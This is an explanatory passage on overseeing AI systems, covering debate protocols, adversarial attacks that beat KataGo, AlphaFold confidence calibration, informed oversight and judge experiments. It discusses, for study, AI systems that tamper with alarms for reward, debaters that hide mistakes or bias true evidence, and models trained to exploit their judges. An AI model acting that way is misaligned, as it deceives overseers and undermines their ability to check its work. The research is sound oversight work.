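Debate can also settle questions that don't look like games. Suppose one debater, Alice, claims that there are 78,499 prime numbers below a million, which is one too many. The judge asks her how many are in each half of the range. She says there are 41,538 below 500,000, which is correct, and 36,961 above, which isn't. Her opponent, Bob, points to the upper half, and Alice must split that in two. After about 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge can test whether it is prime. The judge only has to do some addition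 and one easy test, but Bob has to know which half is wrong in every round.

Chess on ever-larger boards, with no limit on the number of moves, is a harder problem. The number of moves needed to win can grow exponentially with the size of the board, so the judge might not have time to watch a game to the end. Deciding who wins has been proved to be among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time, a class called EXPTIME. It therefore lies outside PSPACE unless the two classes are equal, which most researchers believe they are not. Tournament chess avoids this difficulty because a player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move.

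### From one game to an exact answer

The theorem assumes perfect play, but AlphaZero doesn't play perfectly. Suppose the first program in the stone game had correctly taken two of the eight stones, leaving six. The second program takes one, leaving five. The first program then mistakenly takes one instead of two, leaving four. The second takes one, leaving three, and goes on to win.

The overseer sees the first program lose again, but this time its opening move was the only winning one. The result of a game between imperfect players is evidence about the opening move only if later mistakes are rare. The overseer could have the programs replay the position many times, but if both tend to make the same mistake, the results will be consistently misleading about the move.

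A debate shows a single line of play, but proving that White can force a win takes far more. If each player makes five moves and always has 30 legal options, there are 30<sup>10</sup> possible lines, or about 590 trillion. A proof has to cover only 30<sup>5</sup> of them, about 24 million, because it needs just one good move for White at each turn.

People have calculated exact answers for some games. In 2007, a team led by Jonathan Schaeffer at the University of Alberta announced that perfect play in checkers leads to a draw. Checkers has about 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> positions, but the proof took only about 10<sup>14</sup> calculations because it skipped positions that can't arise if one side follows the recommended moves. The calculations took 18 years, on up to 200 computers at a time.

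Chess endgame tables are more thorough, because they give the value of every position with a limited number of pieces. In 2012, a supercomputer at Moscow State University calculated the first complete set for seven pieces, which took up about 140 terabytes. An overseer can check any entry against the entries for the positions one move later. But each extra piece makes the tables roughly a hundred times larger, and a game starts with 32 pieces, so for most of the game an overseer has to rely on imperfect players.

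### A weak player that beats KataGo

A second copy of a program is a poor critic if it has the same blind spots as the first. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes a different kind of critic, trained to play against the Go program KataGo. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo rather than against itself, and learned only from its own side of the games. It could also run KataGo's network on any position, and it used no human games.

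At 4,096 simulations per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, but the new program won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it. Training the new program took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. With 10 million simulations per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Extra search evidently helps, as we'd expect if KataGo lacks only computation, but it takes a lot of time and computing power.

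Human amateurs can beat the new program, but it defeats KataGo by luring KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones and then capturing the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the method from the game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

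Other programs have similar weaknesses. According to the same paper, Timbers and colleagues trained an opponent that won 65% of its games against a replica of AlphaZero running 800 simulations per move.

These results offer an overseer some encouragement because the rules of Go are enough to show that KataGo made mistakes. A much weaker player could therefore expose them, and anyone can replay the games and count the score. But an overseer who had only watched KataGo play itself would probably have missed these mistakes. According to the paper, many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, apparently without anyone exploiting these weaknesses.

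A loss also doesn't show where the mistake was. KataGo may have been winning, as it estimated, and then failed to defend the ring in time. To find the mistake, an overseer would have to go back through the game and test other moves.

### Three attempts at a repair

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its self-play games from positions in which the ring was already forming. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this repair and two of their own. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they trained a new program with a transformer instead of KataGo's type of network, in case the network's design caused the weakness.

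Each time, they trained a new opponent against the repaired program.

| Repaired program | Simulations per move | New opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo with ring positions in training, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo with more such positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and repair | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

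All four opponents in the table won with variations on the ring. A fifth exploited a different weakness in the December 2023 version, which would give away two stones for no benefit. This opponent won 91% of its games when KataGo ran 512 simulations per move, enough for superhuman play, but it won less often when KataGo searched more.

With the repairs, KataGo quickly learned to beat any particular opponent, and after nine rounds it was harder to exploit. One new opponent, with less than 5% of the repaired program's training computation, won 81% of games at 512 simulations per move but only 4% at 4,096. But KataGo didn't learn the general idea. A program that had learned to handle one kind of ring still failed on the next, though a person finds the different kinds equally easy to deal with.

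Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only copies of itself may never see the positions that would reveal its mistakes. They suggest training against more varied opponents or finding faster ways to produce attackers. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defender.

An overseer should therefore use a critic with a different training history from the system it checks. Passing earlier tests is weak evidence that the system will pass later ones, and failed attacks, however many, do not prove a program safe the way an endgame table would.

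### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

An overseer who understood more of what AlphaZero has learned would need less help from critics. McGrath and colleagues looked for human concepts in AlphaZero's network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people don't have and tried to teach them to four of the world's best chess players.

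The researchers started with positions where AlphaZero's search rated one line of play clearly above another. For each position, they looked for a simple pattern in the network's internal activity that was stronger throughout the higher-rated line than in the other. They treated each pattern as a possible concept and collected other positions that showed it.

They then removed most of the candidates in two steps. First, they trained an early, weaker version of AlphaZero on examples of each concept and tested whether it learned to choose the right moves in new examples. They kept a concept only if the weaker version passed this test and could not already apply the concept before training, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. Second, they removed 27.1% of those left because positions from human games could account for them just as well as positions from AlphaZero's games.

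One of the remaining concepts involves a bishop move that looks like a waste of time. The natural move puts the bishop on a good central square. AlphaZero first uses the bishop to attack a knight, which provokes Black into pushing a pawn, and then retreats it to that same square. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out ahead, but would be losing if the pawn hadn't moved.

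In the study, each grandmaster first tried to solve four puzzles on each of three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's analysis of the same puzzles, without any explanation in words. Finally, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

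Together, they solved 25% of the puzzles before seeing the analysis and 47% after. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for this average, which looks too small. Eight gains, three ties and two losses with a net gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least about 0.3. Even so, the gain is probably not due to luck alone.

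The cause of the players' improvement is less clear. No comparison group practised without AlphaZero's analysis, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. Schut and colleagues also mention that the players may simply have learned to expect strange moves, although players this strong look for those anyway.

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, describes a concept that one grandmaster didn't pick up, which involves gaining space instead of winning back lost material. In the last phase, the grandmaster considered AlphaZero's pawn move but rejected it because Black could reply with a rook move that seemed to keep the extra material. AlphaZero evaluated the rook as badly placed there and kept advancing the pawn. The players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another, perhaps because they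 trusted familiar principles more.

A puzzle counted as solved only if the player chose AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure how well the grandmasters learned to agree with AlphaZero. A player who had learned one of its mistakes would have scored just as well. An overseer also needs to know when AlphaZero is wrong. The bishop example suggests how teaching could help, because it includes a reason that a strong player can test by moving the pawn back and replaying the position.

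Go professionals may have learned from programs on a larger scale. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured "tension" in professional games from 1980 to 2026. Tension is high when many unsettled parts of the board depend on one another. It was fairly steady until 2007, rose after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and has stayed high. Professionals now play at tension levels close to those of the program Leela Zero.

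These records can't show that AI caused the change, despite the paper's title. The rise began years before AlphaGo, although weaker Go programs were already improving by then. The measure also relies on KataGo's estimates of who will control each point. Professionals still make more mistakes as the fights accumulate, so they seem to have learned to enter complicated positions without fully learning to handle them.

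### When nobody can point to the mistake

Suppose AlphaZero evaluates a quiet position as a large advantage for White. An overseer can inspect the lines that its search examined, but the evaluation also depends on millions of numbers in its network, and there may be no short line of play that explains it. A critic may be confident that the evaluation is wrong and still be unable to find the move that refutes it.

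Debate theorists call a general version of this difficulty the **obfuscated arguments problem**. A dishonest debater breaks an easy question into hard ones, so that an honest opponent knows there is a mistake somewhere but can't find it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) note in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that this happened in earlier debate experiments without anyone planning it.

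Their example uses a large number that is the product of two secret primes. Alice claims that the number is prime. Bob can run a fast test that shows it isn't, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob must choose a range to challenge, which Alice then divides into ten smaller ones. For a 300-digit number with two 150-digit factors, Bob would have to guess correctly about 150 times in a row.

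The debate about counting primes worked because Bob could always tell which half was wrong. Irving and colleagues' theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so it doesn't cover the case where Bob can't tell. One earlier protocol, doubly-efficient debate, avoids this problem by making debaters write out the whole argument in a form people could check, but this gives up much of what makes debate efficient.

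Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead let Bob say how unsure he is. Alice is now the **prover** and Bob the **estimator**, and each round goes as follows:

1. Bob has given a probability that the current claim is true. Alice says whether it is too high, too low or about right.
2. Alice breaks the claim into a few smaller ones, and Bob estimates how likely they are to be true.
3. If Bob's new estimates imply a different probability for the current claim, Alice gains points if she predicted the direction of the change and loses points if she got it wrong.
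4. Alice chooses one of the smaller claims for the next round. In the last round, a human judgement takes the place of Bob's new estimates.

Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten smaller ones, exactly one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and bets that 90% is too low, she has a 90% chance of gaining 0.1 and a 10% chance of losing 0.9. Her average gain is zero, so hiding the mistake no longer helps her. She can profit only if she knows something that Bob's estimates don't reflect.

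Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover with a suitable argument is guaranteed a minimum average score, whatever the estimator does. They also prove that for any dishonest prover, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average score low without using vastly more computation than the prover. But the estimator's computation grows quickly with *q*, the number of smaller claims per round. One factor in the formula is 2<sup>3*q*</sup>, which is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten.

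A suitable argument has to be **stable**, meaning that a small chance of error in each smaller claim can't create a large chance of error in the main one. If each smaller claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the main claim must be wrong with probability at most ρε, where ρ is a fixed number. Suppose the main claim is that most of 12 studies find that a drug works, and eight of them do. If two of those eight, chosen at random, are wrong, the majority disappears. Each of the eight has a one in four chance of being wrong, but the main claim is certain to be wrong, so ρ is 4.

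A proof with 100 essential steps fails if even one step is wrong. If we choose the wrong step at random, each step has a 1% chance of being wrong but the proof is certain to fail, so ρ is 100. The prover then has much less to gain from honesty, and training takes longer. With *d* rounds, developers need on the order of ρ<sup>*d*</sup> debates to get a useful training signal. For three rounds, that is about 64 debates when ρ is 4 and a million when ρ is 100.

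The protocol rejects unstable arguments, even correct ones. A dishonest prover therefore can't win with one, but some true claims will fail although both debaters know they are true. The guarantees also hold only on average over many questions, so the verdict on any one question may be wrong. An earlier preprint defined stability incorrectly, which led to an error in its main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects the error.

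By this definition, forced wins in chess are highly unstable. If Black has 30 possible replies and White needs an answer to every one, a single wrong answer ruins the win, so ρ is 30 at that turn. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols could require machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and reserve estimates for claims that depend on many uncertain pieces of evidence. In chess, an overseer could use exhaustive search for short forced wins and try prover-estimator debate on quiet positions, where many small advantages add up and no single reply decides the game.

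## How can an overseer check a system trained on data?

The simplest way to check a system trained on data is to compare its answers with evidence it was never given. An overseer who doubts a chess move can replay the game from the rules, but no rulebook lists the shapes of proteins or the side effects of drugs, so an overseer checking answers about these often needs more data.

### Testing predictions on unpublished measurements

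Protein scientists have run a check of this kind, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), every two years since 1994. It is the contest in which AlphaFold 2 did so well in 2020. Laboratories tell the organisers about structures they are about to solve, and the organisers release only the amino acid sequences (CASP, 2026). Research teams submit predicted shapes before the measured structures are published, so they cannot look up the answers. When the measurements arrive, independent assessors compare them with the predictions.

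In 2020 AlphaFold 2 matched the accuracy of laboratory methods on 70 of nearly 100 proteins, according to The Decoder. The 2022 CASP contest showed a similar jump for complexes, which are made of several chains, but the 2024 contest suggested that progress had levelled off. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that in 2024 the teams did not miss the overall shape of any single protein. Complexes were much harder. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* classes more than 30% of them as highly challenging, especially antibodies attached to their targets, and each team predicted only about a quarter of these correctly.

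The 2026 contest, CASP17, had 269 registered groups and concentrated on weak areas such as antibodies, proteins with few known relatives, and proteins with several shapes. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026) reports that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and antibody complexes. The team's program runs several prediction systems and selects among their answers. The news came from the supercomputer centre, which was part of the winning team, and it gives rankings without accuracy figures. The rankings don't show whether antibodies are still a weak area, because a team can come first in a category where everyone did badly.

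### What a confidence score is worth

Few overseers can wait for a measurement of every protein, so they also rely on AlphaFold's own estimate of how accurate each part of its prediction is. CASP calls such estimates from system developers "consistently reliable". It no longer tests outside methods for rating single-protein predictions, but it still tests them on complexes.

Even if AlphaFold's scores are reliable, a score of 0.8 for the contact between two proteins doesn't necessarily mean the contact has an 80% chance of being right. The overseer still needs to know how often contacts with that score turn out to be right. In *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality*, Elofsson, Sagadinov and Viliuga (2026) convert the scores into probabilities with isotonic calibration, a standard method that compares past scores with past results and assumes only that a higher score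 never means a lower chance of being right.

Suppose we have 300 old predictions with known answers:

| Score | Predictions | Right | Calibrated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.6 | 100 | 40 | 37.5% |
| About 0.7 | 100 | 35 | 37.5% |
| About 0.8 | 100 | 75 | 75% |

The predictions that scored 0.7 did slightly worse than those that scored 0.6, so the method merges the two groups and gives both their combined success rate, 75 out of 200. The next prediction that scores 0.8 gets a probability of 75%.

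Such a probability is an average over the old cases, so it can be badly wrong for an unusual new one. Suppose AlphaFold is 90% confident in each of 1,000 predictions and 900 are right, so its confidence is perfectly calibrated overall. If 950 of the predictions are for ordinary proteins and 50 are for antibody complexes, the 900 correct ones could include 890 ordinary proteins and only 10 antibody complexes. An antibody designer would then find that four out of five of these confident predictions were wrong. AlphaFold's confident mistake about the end of the bacterial protein RfaH, which it had probably memorised in another shape, was one such unusual case.

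Testing AlphaFold on antibodies alone would help, but small tests leave a lot of doubt. If an overseer measures 20 antibody complexes and every prediction is right, the true error rate could still be as high as 14%, since a system with that error rate would get all 20 right about one time in 20.

Some systems are much worse at judging their own answers. In *Dream-Folding-Bench*, Zheng (2026) asked coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs, to predict protein shapes. The agents did reasonably well with access to databases of sequences and structures, and much worse without it. After several attempts at a protein, they were barely better than chance at choosing the best one. An overseer of such an agent needs some other way to rate its attempts.

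An overseer can also use fresh evidence to test a design that nobody understands. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports laboratory tests of proteins based on designs by its language model GPT-6.2. The proteins showed signs of attaching to five different targets. This is the company's own account, and the results aren't due to the language model alone, because specialised biology models helped to supply the sequences and choose which candidates to test. But the laboratory could check whether a protein attached to its target without following the model's reasoning. It would need further tests to find out what else in the body the protein attaches to.

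### When the overseer can't see why an action works

Sometimes an overseer can't trust the evidence. Suppose a company uses an AI system to defend its computer network, and training rewards the system for every day without a sign of an attack. The system can earn that reward by blocking attacks or by tampering with the alarm. The overseer might see every command the system issues and still miss the tampering, because a harmless-looking string of bits can switch off a sensor.

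To reward the right actions, the overseer has to know whatever the agent knows about why an action is good or bad. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the original debate paper with Irving and Amodei, calls this the problem of **informed oversight**.

Christiano argues that a system whose overseer rejects every action they don't understand will lose out to less cautious competitors, because some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover. There is also no clear line between actions people understand and actions they don't, since any action has some consequences that its overseer can foresee and others that they can't.

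An overseer could also have the agent explain itself. This works well when the overseer lacks only a short piece of reasoning, just as anyone given a factor of a large number can check that factor by division. But Christiano points out that an agent can know something because of complicated regularities in its training data, which a short explanation can't convey.

Suppose a bank's fraud detector, trained on ten million card payments, blocks a payment of £83. Its decision combines thousands of weak clues, such as the shop, the amount and the time since the last purchase. Its output might list the time of the payment, 3.07 a.m., as a reason, and the overseer can confirm that time. But the time is suspicious only if similar payments at that hour were often fraudulent, which depends on the ten million records. As with the private hospital records in the earlier example, the overseer lacks the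 information to check this if they can't see the records, and the computation if they can.

Christiano agrees that access to the training data makes the problem less hopeless. But training finds patterns by making an enormous number of small adjustments to a network, and an overseer who studies the same data may not find all of those patterns.

The overseer could use experience as a guide and approve actions that resemble ones that worked before. People reason this way all the time, and Christiano doesn't think we can do without it. In the network example, though, it makes matters worse. If the alarm was off on the days that looked quiet, an overseer relying on experience would approve switching it off again.

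### Questions that training can't mark

In *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* (2020), Alex Flint imagines a world that has machine learning but not Newton's laws. Its astronomers train a network on a few hundred days of observations until it predicts the positions of the planets accurately. They also want to know why the planets move as they do, but they can't read a law of gravity off the millions of numbers in the network.

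Overseers could also train the network to describe what is going on in words. They would have to grade the descriptions, but nobody knows the right answer. They can reward descriptions only for being short and plausible, so the network will learn to produce those, whether or not they match what it uses to predict the planets.

Christiano calls an answer **accessible** if people can check it, or if training a model on questions they can check would also lead it to answer this one correctly. Other answers are **inaccessible**. Flint lists several of Christiano's examples, including these:

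| Accessible | Inaccessible |
|---|---|
| What will Alice say? | What is Alice thinking? |
| What is on my financial statement? | How much money do I really have? |
| What do I see on my screen? | Has someone broken into my computer? |
| Is this argument convincing? | Is this argument correct? |

A model may need to work out an inaccessible answer, such as what Alice is thinking, to predict an accessible one, such as what she will say. The difficulty is getting the model to report its guess about her thoughts. One model might report its best guess about everything, while another might give whatever answer it predicts will score best, which Christiano calls the **instrumental policy**. Both give the same answers to every question people can mark, so marking can't tell them apart, but they may give very different answers about Alice's thoughts.

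One reader of Flint's essay objects that the network may not have discovered gravity. Ancient astronomers predicted the sky quite well with models that had nothing to do with Newton's laws, and a network could do the same. This objection weakens the example, but it doesn't help the astronomers in Flint's example, who then can't even assume that the network contains a correct law to find.

Flint concludes that developers need to look inside a model to judge whether it is honest, because its inputs and outputs aren't enough. He also thinks they should rely more on design, the way engineers build aeroplanes and microwave ovens from parts they understand. Machine learning instead searches through a vast number of possible networks for one that scores well. Christiano answers that search currently produces far more capable AI systems than design does, so he prefers to prepare for a future where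 developers keep using it. He is more hopeful about design in the long run, because AI systems could eventually do the designing. Another commenter points out that even a carefully designed learner becomes hard to understand once it has read a book, because what it knows then also depends on the book.

The planets example also complicates the distinction between information and computation. Many laws could fit a few hundred days of observations and still give different predictions for next year. The astronomers can't determine which law is true by calculating from those observations alone. They have to wait for more observations or decide which laws were more plausible to begin with.

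### Letting people judge the hypotheses

Every method of learning from data has to favour some explanations over others before any data is used, and statisticians call these starting preferences a **prior**. A neural network's prior comes from its design and training method, and nobody chose it to reflect what is plausible in medicine or astronomy. Christiano has proposed replacing it with people's judgement of what is plausible, an approach known as **learning the prior** or imitative generalisation.

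People can't read ten million records, but they can read a hypothesis. So a machine searches for a written hypothesis, *z*, with the highest total of

log *P*(*z*) + Σ log *P*(*y<sub>i</sub>* | *x<sub>i</sub>*, *z*)

*P*(*z*) is how plausible people find the hypothesis *z* before they see the data. Each *x<sub>i</sub>* is what we know about one case, and *y<sub>i</sub>* is what happened. The second term therefore measures how well someone who believed *z* would have predicted all the results. A person could make a few of these predictions, and a machine trained to imitate that person makes the rest.

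Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients who took a new drug, some of whom got a rash. Two hypotheses fit the records well:

- **Gene**: the rash affects people who carry a certain gene.
- **Floor**: the rash affects people who stay on the third floor, where the hospital happened to put nearly all the carriers.

Each hypothesis gives a 90% probability to its prediction for each patient. Gene's prediction is correct for 950 patients and Floor's for 951. That one extra correct prediction makes the records 0.9/0.1 = 9 times as probable under Floor as under Gene. But doctors consider Gene 100 times as plausible, because they know of drugs that react with genes and can think of no reason why a floor would cause a rash. Gene is therefore about 100/9, or 11, times as likely as Floor.

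The choice matters for the next patient, a carrier who will stay on the first floor, because Gene predicts a rash and Floor doesn't. An ordinary network trained on the same records might have learned either pattern, and an overseer who looked only at its accuracy on those records couldn't tell which.

The method can still go wrong. If Floor were right about three more patients than Gene, instead of one, the records would favour it by 9 × 9 × 9, or 729 to 1, enough to outweigh the doctors' judgement. That could happen if the nurses on the third floor were more careful to write down rashes. Further records from the same hospital would repeat the error and make Floor look even better. It would help more if the doctors put a few carriers on another floor.

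A more serious difficulty is that the best hypothesis may be impossible to write down or too long to read. Nobody has managed to write down what AlphaFold has learned about how atoms fit together, and a text containing everything a language model has learned would be far too long for people to read. They would need help from AI systems to judge it, perhaps through debate, and would then have to oversee those systems too. If developers accept only short hypotheses, they may lose a lot of accuracy.

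The search could also find a hypothesis that scores well for the wrong reasons. It might sound more reasonable than it is, or contain an odd phrase that happens to make the imitating machine predict well. People also sometimes judge plausibility poorly; few physicists in 1850 would have given quantum mechanics a high score.

### Counting facts separately from steps

In learning the prior, people judge a whole explanation, whereas in doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced in 2023, they judge only the point where two AI systems disagree. Doubly-efficient debate also measures separately how much reasoning an overseer must do and how many outside facts they must obtain.

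The task has to be a procedure with definite steps. Most steps are ordinary computation, but some query an oracle. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, the oracle can be a person, a search engine or a sensor.

Say a town council has received 5,000 letters about a new road and wants to know how many of them object to it. The procedure is to ask a person whether each letter objects, then add up the answers. One AI system, Alice, writes out an answer for every letter along with a running total, which ends at 2,731. Her opponent, Bob, may stop her at any line he thinks is wrong. The council checks only that line, and whoever was right about it wins.

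| How the council checks the total | Additions | Letters read |
|---|---|---|
| Without help | About 5,000 | 5,000 |
| With unlimited computing power but no debate | Free | 5,000 |
| With debate, if Bob disputes an addition | 1 | 0 |
| With debate, if Bob disputes a letter | 0 | 1 |

The column of additions measures the council's computation gap, and the column of letters measures its information gap. With a faster computer, the council could do the additions sooner, but it would still have all the letters to read. Debate can reduce both gaps, as long as Bob notices Alice's mistakes and the council can get any letter he picks.

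Treating a human judgement as an outside fact is partly a choice. A laboratory measurement may contain information that no calculation could supply, but a sufficiently detailed simulation of a council officer might predict what she would say about a letter. The formal model leaves out this possibility, which is reasonable for an overseer who has no such simulation.

Some letters will be ambiguous, and two officers may read the same one differently. The protocol therefore lets the oracle answer at random, with fixed probabilities. For each step, Alice states the probability that the answer is yes. The two debaters then pick the answer to continue with using a random number they generate together, so that neither can control it. If Bob thinks Alice's probability is wrong, he stops the debate. The overseer then puts that one question to the oracle many times and compares the share of yes answers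 with Alice's figure.

The number of repeated questions is

192*d*<sup>2</sup> · ln 100

where *d* is 150*K*, rounded up. *K* measures how sensitive the final answer is to small errors. If every probability in the procedure is off by 0.01, the probability of the final answer changes by at most 0.01*K*. The number of steps doesn't appear in the formula, so the overseer asks the same number of questions about a procedure with a thousand steps as about one with a billion.

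However, if *K* is 1, that number is about 20 million. A computer can read a sensor that many times, but a council can't ask its officers that many questions about a letter. These constants come from a proof of a strong guarantee, and a practical version would presumably give a weaker guarantee and need far fewer questions. Counting queries separately still matters, because a protocol that needs almost no computation can be impractical if a person has to answer every query.

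The debaters need the oracle too. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* has both of them estimate each probability by sampling the step repeatedly. In practice, they would have to learn to predict most human judgements from a limited number of real ones. Bob also needs access to the same facts as Alice. If only Alice had seen the letters, he could check her additions but could not tell which letters she had misread.

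### Do real judges benefit from debate?

The theory assumes the judge gets the disputed point right. In experiments with fallible judges, the results depend a great deal on what the judge lacked.

Carro and colleagues summarise the earlier experiments. In 2022, one-turn and two-turn debates didn't help people answer hard questions about a story. In 2023 and 2024, longer debates did help when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. Kenton and colleagues (2024) also tested judges who had all the relevant material but were less able than the debaters. For these judges, debate worked better than a single AI adviser but little better than answering alone. It could reduce accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was a copy of the same model. The models in that study are several generations old, but later researchers still use its comparison between a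 judge who lacks a text and one who lacks skill.

Carro and colleagues ran their own debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and hid no text from the judges. The debates covered ten topics, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules). The team wrote ten pairs of true and false statements about each topic, and the debaters defended the statements in each pair over three turns of at most 100 words each.

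The team recruited 507 people online and gave each person one debate or consultation to judge. About half started with the right general idea of the topic and half with the wrong one. Everyone chose a statement before and after judging, and said how confident they were.

| What the human judges did | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Questioned one AI adviser, who might be defending either statement | 51.3% | 48.8% |
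| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then answered a different question on the same topic | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Read a debate, with groups then voting | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Read a debate, with votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvement from reading a debate is probably real, since a change this large would be unlikely to arise by chance. But random guessing would be right half the time, so most of the rise from 41.3% to 57.6% only brought judges up to that level. The percentages fit a group of roughly 90 people, which is too few to be sure that 57.6% is better than guessing. The gain on a question other than the one debated could easily be luck. Still, the adviser made people more confident without making them more accurate, which debate did not do.

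After a debate, people's confidence was a better guide to whether they were right. Among those whose confidence was at least 75 out of 100, 74% were right. An overseer could act on the confident verdicts and look for more evidence about the rest, although this would leave many questions undecided.

Voting improved accuracy more than discussion did. The voting figures combine judgements that people had already made, so they required no extra debates. When other participants talked in small groups after the debate, their accuracy stayed almost the same, at about 62%.

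The researchers also collected more than 75,000 judgements from language models. Most of the larger models were right about 85–93% of the time before they read anything, presumably because they had learned the facts in training, so debate could add little. Among those that started without an assigned belief, only GPT-5.2 improved by more than chance could easily explain. A small model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, evidently because the debaters talked it out of many answers it had known.

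In another version, the team told each model to start with a particular belief about the topic. When given a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%. The team also told the models to change their minds if the arguments were good enough, so the results may partly reflect how each model balanced conflicting instructions.

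Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, and less when judges must give up something they already believe. This fits both the contrast between people and models and the earlier experiments with hidden texts. They admit they didn't vary the judges' knowledge directly, and that no outside experts checked their statements.

When panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach agreement, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. This should worry anyone who plans to replace human overseers with groups of identical models. A judge who disagreed with the other two changed its answer 53.8% of the time, compared with 5.1% for judges in the majority. Even when agreement was not required, lone dissenters who were right changed their answers more often than those who were wrong. Panels of seven judges drawn from five different models improved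 from 58.3% to 64.3% after discussion, although these judges also had different assigned personalities, which may have contributed.

Developers can also use a judge's verdicts to train the debaters, in which case every mistake the judge makes affects what the debaters learn. Lechner and colleagues showed that even a few wrong verdicts can do serious harm in the worst case. According to Carro and colleagues, training with a weak AI judge in one 2026 experiment made models better at mathematics but also taught them to exploit the judge. In another experiment, models trained through debate exploited flaws in their reward less than models trained only on an AI system's ratings.

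### True evidence that points the wrong way

A judge can reach the right verdict and still come away with a false impression. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The debater arguing that it is can choose evidence that also hints at neglected maintenance, although nobody has asked about the cause.

Suppose the bridge has 40 cracks, and any five of them would prove it unsafe. Ten are due to rust and 30 to a mistake in the original design. Alice shows the overseer five of the rust cracks. Everything she says is true, and the overseer correctly concludes that the bridge is unsafe, but may then blame rust alone and sue the maintenance company. Bob is arguing that the bridge is safe, so he has no reason to mention the 30 design cracks.

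The paper proves a result of this kind for doubly-efficient debate. Alice must report probabilities that are close to the truth, but she can make each one slightly too high or too low without giving Bob grounds for a successful challenge. If she always errs in a direction that depends on some hidden fact, the pattern reveals more about that fact as the debate goes on. If her errors are half as large, the pattern takes about four times as many rounds to show.

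This theorem measures how much the debate reveals about the hidden fact. It doesn't show that anyone would notice the pattern or believe something false because of it, and the paper reports no experiments with judges. Its evidence that the danger is real comes from other recent work, in which language models manipulated beliefs without making directly false claims.

As a partial remedy, the paper also proposes letting Bob challenge the average of Alice's recent reports as well as any single one. Honest errors tend to cancel out over many reports, but a consistent bias doesn't. Averaging 100 reports can reveal a bias about a tenth the size of the smallest one detectable from a single report. However, the overseer has to consult the oracle about every report in the average, instead of just one.

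An average won't help with the cracks, because every crack Alice showed was real and there is no correct average to compare them with. Before blaming the maintenance company, an overseer should hold a separate debate about what caused the damage, in which the opposing side would have good reason to bring up the design.
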